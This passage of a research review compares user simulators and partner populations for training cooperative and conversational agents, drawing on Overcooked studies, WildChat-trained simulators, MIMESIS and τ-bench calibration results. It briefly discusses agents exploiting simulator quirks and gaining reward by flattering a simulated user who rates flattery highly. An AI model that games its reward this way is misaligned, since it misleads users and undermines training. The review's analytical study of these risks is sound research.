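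| 32 cooks learning together | Many, updated | about 4.1 |
| Imitation of human play | One, frozen | 4.5 |
| 32 cooks in three versions each | Many, frozen | 12.3 |

The frozen population performed much better than the other two methods, which were nearly equal. In this larger study, a co-trained population improved on self-play, unlike the population of three in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues.

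After every two games, participants also said which partner they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over each of the others, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the human imitation (p = 0.047). They also preferred the agent trained with the human imitation to the co-trained one, even though they delivered about as many dishes with each.

The agents' movements may explain why people liked some partners better. In kitchens with two pots, people used their favourite pot about 57% of the time, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its favourite 55.5% of the time. All the other agents strongly preferred one pot. One participant said that some partners moved around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved away.

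The result supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. An agent that never trained with human data did better with people than one trained with an imitation of them. But the imitation was built from little data, and a better one might have reversed the result. Strouse and colleagues collected 60,000 time steps of human play and used half of it for the training partner. At the speed of the test games, that is about 100 minutes of play across five kitchens.

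### Unskilled partners made the difference

The saved versions of each cook mattered more than the number of cooks. In competitive games, developers keep past versions of an opponent to stop players from cycling through the same strategies. In this cooking game, the early versions serve as partners who aren't good at the game.

Strouse and colleagues trained more agents with different frozen populations, each built from 32 cooks. In some populations, they varied the size of the cooks' networks and removed the memory from half of the networks. The table shows the average number of dishes delivered in a game of 540 time steps.

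| Test partner | Three versions, one design | Finished version only, one design | Finished version only, four designs | Three versions, four designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Removing the unskilled versions cut deliveries with the human imitation by more than half. Varying the network design recovered some of the loss, but did not improve results when the unskilled versions were present. Similarly, in the restaurant task, a new simulator helped only if it did something the others did not.

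The untrained test partners give Fictitious Co-Play an advantage because its agent had practised with partners just like them. The human imitation is a fairer test because the agent had not trained with anything like it.

The number of cooks had a smaller effect:

| Cooks trained | Dishes delivered with the human imitation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 10.4 |
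| 128 | 10.8 |

An agent trained with 12 partners (four cooks in three versions each) delivered 8.4 dishes, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 experts. Increasing the number of cooks beyond 32 brought gains within the noise. The variance formula for simulators with correlated errors predicts this kind of levelling off, because cooks that learned by the same method towards the same goal will share some habits.

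Real participants had the same difficulty with an agent that had trained only with experts. Fictitious Co-Play led that agent by 14.4 standard errors and the co-trained population by 8.2. The two figures come from separate analyses and are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that 32 frozen experts were worse training partners than 32 experts who learned together.

That changes the meaning of the headline result, because Fictitious Co-Play differed from the co-trained population in two ways. Its partners were frozen, and two thirds of them were not fully trained. When only the freezing differed, the frozen population probably did worse. The study did not test a co-trained population that also practised with its own early versions, and such a population might have matched Fictitious Co-Play.

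A set of language models that are all articulate and well organised resembles the 32 experts, even if each has its own style. The Overcooked results favour adding simulated users who misunderstand, dither or do nothing useful for a while. This might not work in conversation, since masking also made users less helpful but brought no reliable benefit under ordinary GRPO.

Overcooked differs from conversation in other ways. The cooks began with no knowledge of how people behave, so they had no reason to settle on human conventions. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human language, so an agent and simulator that train together would have to drift a long way before people failed to understand them. This makes updating a simulator safer in conversation than in Overcooked, at least for a while. But a cook has six possible actions, while an agent that writes freely has far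 more ways to find and exploit a partner's quirks. Strouse and colleagues expect that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

### Preferences, scale and varied tasks

All 32 cooks in Fictitious Co-Play had the same goal of delivering as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) starts from the observation that people may have other goals. If a kitchen offers both onions and tomatoes and the person prefers to cook with tomatoes, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play copes badly because none of its training partners had that preference.

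The remedy is to give the training partners different goals. In one kitchen, the researchers drew each partner's reward for picking up a tomato from 0, 10 and 20, and its reward for putting an onion in the pot from −3, 0 and 3. They could also remove the reward for completed orders, which produces a partner with no incentive to complete the shared task. Varying only the starting weights would be very unlikely to produce such a partner. The equivalent for a user simulator is to vary what the customer wants from the conversation as well as how they talk.

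The same work compared the routes of human players with those of networks trained to imitate them, and the networks did not cover the full range of human play. An agent's score with these networks is therefore an incomplete test of how well it plays with people. This is a reason to trust the results with 114 participants more than the tables of dishes delivered when the agent was paired with an imitation network.

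Other researchers have combined diverse simulated partners with human data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott and colleagues trained agents with several imitations of human play instead of one. According to Strouse and colleagues, those agents cooperated more robustly with unfamiliar agents, but the idea still needed to be tested with people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a single generative model that learns from a simulated population and then from a limited amount of human play. The model can supply many different partners, so a population does not need separate networks. Training one GPT-2 simulator on conversations pooled from several simulators applied a similar idea to the restaurant task.

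The levelling off at 32 cooks may also be a limit of that population. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* argues that earlier methods focused on making small populations diverse and neglected the benefits of larger ones, because training many separate agents takes too much computation. Its method, Scalable Population Training, has the agents share part of one network and adds a term to the training objective that keeps their behaviour distinct. It outperformed existing methods in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on each other's hints.

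Agents can develop private conventions that no person would immediately understand. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable.

Varied partners may not be the only way to prevent such habits. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and suspected that self-play would work better if one agent had to handle many. A convention such as always using the top pot is useless in a kitchen without one. Jha and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained agents with a single partner across a very large number of automatically generated kitchens. When cooperating with people, these agents rivalled those trained with varied partners.

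This complicates the choice between the two remedies, because it suggests that varied tasks can partly substitute for varied partners. Developers of conversational agents already use many tasks, and that has not been enough. The agent in the LOGIGEN experiment practised on automatically generated tasks in many settings, but still came to depend on its predictable simulator. New tasks can break habits tied to a task, such as a route around a particular kitchen, but not habits tied to a simulated customer, whose style of speaking stays the same from one task to the next.

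### One adversary or several

Unlike the Overcooked partners, which shared the agent's reward, the adversaries in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2020) learn to disturb a simulated robot while it learns to keep moving. Training with one adversary did not consistently make the robot robust, and new adversaries could easily exploit its policy. In this fairly direct comparison of one updated partner with many, drawing from several adversaries that all kept learning produced more robust policies, which also coped better with unfamiliar physical conditions. But the population did only about as well as domain randomisation, which varies the physics at random without training any adversary. For these robots, updating the population had little advantage over fixed random variation, although it did avoid a failure of domain randomisation.

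### The grid, filled in

| | Frozen during training | Updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| **One partner** | *MIMESIS*; Verbalized Sampling; an imitation of human play in Overcooked | The updated customer in *IB-RL*; self-play in Overcooked |
| **Many partners** | The mixture of restaurant simulators; Fictitious Co-Play | Co-Training; co-trained populations in Overcooked; several robot adversaries |

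*EAU* is hard to place, because its coding agent could change the simulated user but also changed much else.

*One Model, All Roles* (2026) applies self-play to conversation by training a single model to play every participant in social role-play and in the party game Werewolf. The trained models showed abilities such as empathy and persuasion. It would be worth testing whether they still show these abilities when the other participants are human, because self-play was the weakest of the four methods with people in the larger Overcooked study.

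Four cells give six possible comparisons, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Comparison | In conversation | In Overcooked, with people |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen, one updated | Updated ahead in car sales | Frozen human imitation ahead of self-play |
| One frozen, many frozen | Mixture about level with its best member in the restaurant task, far behind it in car sales | Many ahead, with unskilled versions included |
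| One frozen, many updated | Many updated ahead by up to 14% | Human imitation ahead in 2019, level in 2021 |
| One updated, many frozen | Updated ahead in car sales, against a weak mixture | Many frozen ahead, with unskilled versions included |
| One updated, many updated | No clear test | Many ahead with 32 partners, not with 3 |
| Many frozen, many updated | No clear test | Frozen ahead with unskilled versions, probably behind without them |

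No published experiment appears to have made any of the six comparisons in conversation with equal compute. This matters because an updated simulator needs training throughout the run, while a frozen one only produces replies. A developer who freezes the simulator can use the saved compute for more conversations, a larger simulator or several different ones. If two agents hold the same number of conversations, the one with the updated simulator has therefore used more compute.

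In the Overcooked study, Fictitious Co-Play and the co-trained population used similar amounts of training. Fictitious Co-Play trained 32 cooks as frozen partners and then one more agent, which took about 33 billion time steps. The co-trained population also had 32 cooks and would have needed about 32 billion steps if each had trained for its full billion. The finished self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents had equal amounts of practice, but training the frozen partners brought Fictitious Co-Play's total to about 33 times that of self-play. With only four partner cooks, the total would still have been about five times as large.

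In conversation, unlike in Overcooked, a developer can create a frozen population without training each member from scratch, by writing persona prompts or calling several existing models. Updating a population of language models means training all of them, and each may be as large as the agent. In a comparison with equal compute, a frozen population would therefore allow more interactions with the agent than it did in Overcooked, and Co-Training would have to overcome a larger compute disadvantage than its reported gains account for.

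## Can one fixed simulator trained on human data do as well?

Adding simulators or updating them may help mainly by making simulated users more like people. If so, a developer could get much the same benefit by training one simulator on what real users write and then freezing it. Agents trained with such simulators have outperformed agents trained with ordinary role-playing simulators, and in one study the advantage held with real people. But nobody has compared a frozen human-trained simulator with a large, varied population. In the car-sales study, updating a fine-tuned customer simulator also worked better than freezing it.

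### Four simulators under one training recipe

Suh and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, keeping the judges, scoring rules and learning method the same and changing only the simulated user. Every simulator ran on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The plain role-player followed a prompt describing how users behave and what this user wanted.
- The second role-player had the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a real user's first message.
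- The third also opened with a real message and received a persona drawn from a small pool.
- The human-trained simulator opened with a real message too, but had been fine-tuned on WildChat to write the rest.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 269,000 English conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It learned to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned when users end a conversation, whereas the role-players almost never ended one.

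The main automated test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that the simulator had not seen. Each assistant wrote the last reply in a recorded conversation. Three language models that had not served as judges in training then checked the reply against about 11 requirements. An assistant won a comparison if it met more requirements than its rival, and a tie counted as half a win. The last column below comes from a different test, in which the assistants talked to a held-out simulator and judges scored them out of 100.

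| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Requirements met | Score with the held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Role-player, real first message and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Human-trained simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% | 82.8 |

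A smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same ranking.

Personas contributed little on WildBench. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the assistant trained with only a real first message, which is well within the 2.8-point margin of error of an even split. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator won 58.5% of comparisons with the persona-trained assistant. This is a weak test of simulator populations, though, because there were only a handful of hand-written personas and one model played them all.

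The human-trained simulator helped most with open-ended work. The assistant trained with it met 10 to 13 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, role play and editing than the assistant trained with the plain role-player. The two assistants showed no detectable difference in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends mostly on solving the problem and less on how the assistant deals with the user.

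### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

The held-out simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, that did not overlap with the first simulator's data. But the two simulators shared a base model, a data source and a training method, which probably favoured the assistant trained with the first simulator.

That advantage can't explain the scores with the role-players. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator scored 88.7, 87.5 and 84.8 with the three role-players, though it had not encountered any of them in training. The assistants that had each trained with one of these role-players scored 88.5, 86.8 and 83.8 with that same role-player.

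An assistant that had learned to exploit its simulator should have had an advantage with that simulator. None of the three did, so their poorer results elsewhere may reflect a lack of practice with realistic users more than exploitation. That practice mattered more in longer conversations. When the human-trained simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it had a growing lead over the one trained with a real first message and a role-player as conversations got longer, but the gap stayed about the same when the role-player played the user.

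### Larger simulators

If role-players fell short only because the language model was too weak, a better model should have helped. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona role-player with two from the newer Qwen3 series, and also fine-tuned human-trained simulators in three sizes. These are the win rates of the resulting assistants over the untrained one on WildBench:

| Simulator | Model | Win rate |
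|---|---|---|
| Role-player with personas | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Human-trained | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Human-trained | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Human-trained | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75.0% |

The smallest human-trained simulator produced a better assistant than the largest role-player. Making the human-trained simulators larger helped, but nearly all of the improvement came from going from 14 to 32 billion parameters.

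*Flipping the Dialogue* (2026), an earlier paper on models fine-tuned to write as users, found that better assistants made worse user simulators. A developer who fills a population with the strongest available assistants may therefore be choosing some of the least realistic users. The paper also found that GPT-4o's success rate in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a model trained on human data played the user.

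### The result with people

In the study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8). They preferred it to the assistant trained with the plain role-player 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1). The plain role-player's assistant was preferred to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time.

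Suh and colleagues did not include the persona-trained assistant, so their study doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between persona training and human training. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fine-tuning, because the human-trained simulator started from real first messages and the plain role-player did not. On WildBench, real first messages alone accounted for 3.0 points of the 7.9-percentage-point gap between the assistants trained with these two simulators. Participants did only writing tasks, where human training had looked most useful, so their preference might be weaker for other work.

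The study also provides little evidence about exploitation over a long training run. Each assistant trained for roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, and the researchers picked a version from the point where its reward stopped rising. The decline in the LOGIGEN temperature experiment took about three times as long to appear.

### Real conversations without a simulator

The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator. It read real conversations up to some user message, wrote the next reply and received a score for that reply alone. On WildBench it met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator, and it won 57.9% of its comparisons with the persona-trained assistant.

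WildBench suits this kind of training because it also tests a single reply to a recorded conversation. But the assistant did well in live conversation too, scoring 80.9 with the held-out simulator, compared with 82.8 for the best assistant and 76.8 for the persona-trained one. Much of the benefit of a human-trained simulator may therefore come from exposure to real users' messages, which a developer can get more cheaply without one. However, training on recorded conversations can't reward a clarifying question for what it makes possible two turns later. This assistant also wasn't tested with human participants.

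### MIMESIS and its 13 behaviours

*MIMESIS* (October 2026) puts much more work into the simulator before freezing it. Its main version is a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, trained in three stages:

1. The model learns to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of text.
2. It trains on ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people recorded why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these it learns to write a private thought before each message.
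3. It trains by reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which has it play difficult customers in support conversations.

The difficult behaviours came from ThoughtTrace. GPT-5.6 labelled every instance it found and grouped the labels into 13 kinds. The most common by far was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements once the assistant had made progress, declining to answer a clarifying question, and blaming the assistant for not guessing information the user had left out.

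In the support task, the simulator receives one of the behaviours, or none in a third of cases, and talks to a frozen agent. Its reward is

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where $e$ scores whether the behaviour appears, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ whether the conversation is natural and $c$ whether the customer stays consistent with the task. The program halves the reward if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency with the task counts for only a tenth of the total, so a simulated customer can earn a high reward while getting part of the scenario wrong.

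The simulator can also overdo a trait, as prompted personas do. In one retail task, the customer is reluctant to share personal details. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. GPT-5.5, playing the same customer, gave them immediately. The 9-billion-parameter simulator kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

### The calibration test

On τ-bench, a fixed agent's success rate is 63.6% when real people play the customer and about 20 points higher when leading models do. With every simulator trained to play the customer, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real people.

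A simulator can match the average success rate with real users by accident, by making some tasks too easy and others too hard. *MIMESIS* therefore also groups the tasks by difficulty, measures the gap between success rates with simulated and real users in each group, and averages the gaps. The average gap was about 7 percentage points for its simulator, 14 for the best of the earlier trained simulators, and 19 for GPT-5.5.

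Difficulty affects how much an agent can learn from GRPO, because a group in which every attempt succeeds provides no training signal. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent with an 83% success rate would succeed in all eight attempts in about 23% of groups, while an agent with a 63.6% success rate would do so in fewer than 3%.

The simulator is well calibrated, but in another test, a language model could still tell the simulator's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

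### Agents trained with MIMESIS

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent by the same method, with either GPT-5.5 or the frozen simulator as the user. They used five of the environments from *UserRL* for training, and those five plus three more for testing. Nine models not used in training played the test users.

The agent trained with the human-trained simulator outscored the agent trained with GPT-5.5, whichever of the nine simulators played the user. Their mean scores were 29.5 and 26.1, and the untrained agent's was 18.5 (calculated from the published scores). The difference between the two trained agents ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus refused to play the user in the persuasion environment, so every agent scored zero there, which probably narrowed the difference with Opus.

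The improvement was uneven across environments. Averaged over the nine users, scores rose from 6.3 to 20.5 in FunctionGym, but only from 14.1 to 15.6 on the customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where the simulator was so well calibrated. On those tasks, scores stayed the same or fell with four of the nine users.

People supplied the data for the simulator and the target for its calibration, but none of them talked to the trained agents, and *MIMESIS* describes transfer to human users as untested. It compares the simulator only with a general assistant model playing the user, not with varied personas or an updated simulator. The simulator's extra difficulty may also have helped the agents as much as its likeness to people. *MIMESIS* found that a simulator trained without the 13 behaviours was less human-like, but does not report how agents trained with that simulator performed.

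### Simulators that also judge the agent

Human training made much less difference in a second study from October 2026. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulators based on 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. The first was prompted to role-play a user, and the second was fine-tuned on WildChat. The third was fine-tuned on the same conversations, but before each message it also wrote a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, consisting of a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and any complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training examples for these assessments by guessing what the real users had been thinking, whereas the thoughts in ThoughtTrace came from the users themselves.

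When the same external judge supplied the reward, the resulting assistants met 39.8%, 40.6% and 41.1% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 28.8% for the untrained assistant. Training with any of the simulators helped a great deal, but the choice among them hardly mattered. The trained assistants' scores differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and repeated tests of a single assistant varied by up to one point.

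Suh and colleagues started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in their smaller experiment. Their role-player with a real first message, the closest match to the prompted one here, produced an assistant that met 37.8% of the requirements, compared with 42.9% for their human-trained simulator. The difference was 5.1 points, against 0.8 for Naous and colleagues.

Conversation length may partly explain the disagreement. Naous and colleagues trained on conversations with only two simulated messages after the real opening, while Suh and colleagues allowed up to four. A role-player has fewer chances to behave unrealistically in two messages. The simulators also differed in size, and the assistants received their rewards differently, so the cause remains unknown.

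When the third simulator's own ratings replaced the external judge, its assistant met 41.4% of the requirements, and training took less than half the computation. The risk is that the assistant then has only one model to exploit. If the simulated user rates flattery highly, flattery raises the reward directly, as it could with the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. WildBench scores showed no sign of harm in this run, but no people tested the assistants.

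### A population inside one model

Suh and colleagues argue that each conversation with a human-trained simulator in effect samples from many kinds of user. Probability theory supports them, at least for a perfect simulator. Suppose that users of type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of the real population and send message $u_t$ with probability $P_i(u_t \mid C_{t-1})$, where $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. A simulator that predicts the next message as well as possible uses

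$$P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}) = \sum_i P(i \mid C_{t-1})\,P_i(u_t \mid C_{t-1})$$

It weights each type by how likely the user is to belong to it, judging by the earlier messages. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole conversation gives

$$\prod_t P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}) = \sum_i w_i \prod_t P_i(u_t \mid C_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side describes a program that draws one type of user at the start and uses it for the whole conversation. Suppose 20% of users are impatient and send a curt message 80% of the time, while the rest do so 10% of the time. After one curt message, the chance that the user is impatient rises from 20% to 67%, so the simulator sends another curt message 57% of the time. Two curt messages in a row then occur in 13.6% of conversations, exactly as they would if the program had drawn the user's type first.

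An agent trained with this simulator therefore maximises the mean reward, with each type of user weighted by how common it is. The developer can't easily give rare users more weight, because the types have no labels. The developer also can't give every attempt in a GRPO group the same kind of user, as explicit personas would allow, because the simulator may be impatient in one attempt and patient in another.

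Real simulators also fall short of the ideal. Suh and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 0.7 and, at each step, sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. Both settings made unusual messages rarer, so the simulated users were probably more alike than real users are. They also shared one network's flaws, as personas do.

### Does realism explain the gains from variety?

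Several earlier results fit the idea that variety helps by making simulated users more like real ones. Masking made users more varied but not more realistic, and it brought no reliable gain under ordinary GRPO. The personas found by search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which may have helped with real people, were selected for similarity to human users as well as for variety. Verbalized Sampling can also be understood as restoring replies that real people would give.

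Other results count against using one human-trained simulator. In the restaurant task, the three simulators trained on human conversations produced worse systems on average than hand-written rules did. In Overcooked, a frozen population made without human data beat an imitation of human play. But in both tasks, the human-trained simulators had little data. WildChat provided about 200 times as many conversations as the restaurant task, so whether one human-trained simulator is enough may depend on the amount of human data.

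The experiments with human-trained simulators can't show how much variety helps, because those simulators are probably both more varied and more realistic than role-players. To separate the two effects, one could fine-tune a single simulator on human conversations, then train one agent with the simulator's full range of replies and another with only its most typical ones. If the second agent did as well with people as the first, variety would have added little.

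### Keeping the simulator realistic

The main limitation Suh and colleagues name is that the simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes. Their simulator learned how people reacted to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so it could go out of date like any other frozen simulator.

One suggestion is to start each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continue for only a few turns, so errors have less time to build up. But an assistant that sees only one or two turns ahead may never learn that a clarifying question helps later. Another option is to periodically collect new conversations with the current assistant and retrain the simulator on them, which would turn a fixed human-trained simulator into a co-evolving one.

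Suitable data may not exist for every job. A simulator trained on open-ended chat can't simply play a τ-bench customer, who has to follow long, detailed instructions. The study by Suh and colleagues was also entirely in English.

None of these studies, including *MIMESIS* and the one by Naous and colleagues, trained a population of simulators on human data and kept updating it. The car-sales study came closest. Its simulated customer was fine-tuned, kept learning, and was sometimes replaced by an earlier version of itself.

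## How well do results with simulators predict results with real users?

Developers use simulators to train agents and to predict how well finished agents will do with people. Such predictions are useful because tests with people need large samples. If two agents each succeed about 64% of the time, it takes roughly 700 conversations with each to measure the difference between them to within 5 percentage points. Simulated conversations cost far less, but in several comparisons the success rates estimated from them were off by 10 to 20 percentage points.

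### Training and forecasting

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, gave the two jobs separate definitions. A training simulator should act as users would in the same situation, so its quality is the similarity between its policy and theirs:

$$\max_{\pi_{U^*}}\; \text{sim}(\pi_{U^*}, \pi_U)$$

When a simulator is used for forecasting, each agent $A$'s performance with simulated users, $M(A,U^*)$, should be close to its performance with real users, $M(A,U)$.

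Ranking agents correctly is easier than predicting their scores. Suppose two agents score 0.10 and 0.20 with real users. They score 0.05 and 0.80 with one simulator, and 0.15 and 0.25 with another. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but the first shows a gap of 0.75 between them when the real gap is 0.10.

In their experiments, Bernard and Balog found several pairs of simulators in which the one that behaved more like real users predicted results with them less accurately. This can happen because errors in a simulator's behaviour can cancel out in the average. A simulated customer who reveals too much makes the agent's job easier, and one who misstates an order number makes it harder, so the average success rate may still match the rate with real users. An agent that trains with both customers still learns from two kinds of unrealistic behaviour.

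A simulator's similarity to real users is also only a rough guide to how well it trains a system. In the restaurant task, volunteers found the simulator that trained the best system less realistic than one that trained a worse system.

### Measuring the gap with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports the largest direct comparison. In the study, 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, and 31 simulators then played the customers in the same tasks. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

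They summarise each simulator in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four scores cover behaviour: style, how the user gives out information, how it handles uncertainty, and how it reacts to errors. For each feature of behaviour, with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with only 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. The fifth score compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The sixth is based on the calibration error, which, as in the *MIMESIS* calibration test, is the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users among tasks of similar difficulty.

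The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index. Separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

The published scores also show how the two jobs come apart. In this table, the behaviour column averages the four behavioural scores:

| User | Behaviour (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 91.7 | 8.1 points |
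| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 points |

As a user simulator, GPT-4o behaved less like people than GPT-5.1 did, but it predicted the agent's success much better, and nearly as well as another group of people did.

Predicting the benchmark's reward is also different from predicting what users will think. Of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those it counted as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partly successful. The participants were playing assigned roles, so customers with money at stake may judge differently.

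A simulator can predict an agent's average success rate closely and still be far off at particular levels of task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted τ-bench retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than 5 points below the simulated average. But within each difficulty level, the simulated and real success rates differed by 15.1 points on average. With real customers, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

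Some of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to make the forecasts. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, giving a forecast of zero.

The forecasts were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English (SAE). The calibration error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 points for SAE speakers. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers, compared with 50.6% with SAE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap in success was 19 points, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group.

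Changing the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to as much as 75.9%. Averaging results over several models would make a forecast depend less on any one of them, but it would not show that an agent serves speakers of one dialect worse unless some of the simulated customers wrote in that dialect.

### Do mixtures of simulators behave more like people?

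*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining simulators covers more of what real users do. The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers then grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

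If $P$ is the share of real conversations in each cluster and $Q$ the share of simulated ones, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the simulator leaves out common human behaviour or adds behaviour that people rarely show. In the mixtures below, the program chose one of two simulators at random for each conversation.

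| Simulated user | Gap in coding | Gap in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Different real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b | 0.257 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
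| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.4 brought simulated behaviour closer to real behaviour on both tasks, but in coding the gap between them was still eight times the gap between two sets of real users. Mehri and colleagues tried 11 pairs of simulators on two tasks, and the mixture beat the better simulator in the pair in 13 of 22 comparisons. Results with UserLM-8b need some caution because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

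With fixed clusters, the divergence of an equal mixture can't exceed the average of its members' divergences, so the right test is whether the mixture beats its better member. Mixing is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which of two simulators is more realistic, because it avoids the risk of choosing the worse one.

Mixing simulators helps less when they share the same gaps, and many do. The divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons, far smaller than the distance from any of them to real users. When Gemini played a coder, it seldom produced the terse, businesslike commands that real coders write, and it added thanks and greetings that they leave out. Adding an equally polite model to the mix can't supply the missing commands.

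Realism also varied with the task. HumanLM-opinion, a fine-tuned simulator, matched real coders about as well as Gemini did, with a gap of 0.247, but scored only 46.9 on the index for τ-bench customers. Mehri and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether mixtures predict an agent's success better or train better agents.

### Successes that depend on a simulator's mistake

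A conversation can succeed partly because the simulated user broke its instructions. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call this "illusory success" and measure it as

$$\frac{\text{successes in which the simulator broke a rule}}{\text{all successes}}$$

The share ranged from 48.1% to 60.6% for the existing simulation methods tested. In many of these conversations, the simulated customer revealed important information too early or gave in when the agent struggled.

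ARGUS, their own simulator, reduced the share to 33.6%. It keeps the customer's unfinished goals on a stack. For each message, it first adds, removes or edits goals, then writes a message that fits the updated stack. This makes ARGUS less likely to drop a goal or end the conversation too soon.

When the simulator followed its rules better, the agent's success rate rose in some tasks and fell in others. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model playing the customer, switching from the standard method to ARGUS raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail tasks but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline tasks. A simulator's mistakes can make a task easier or harder, so a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

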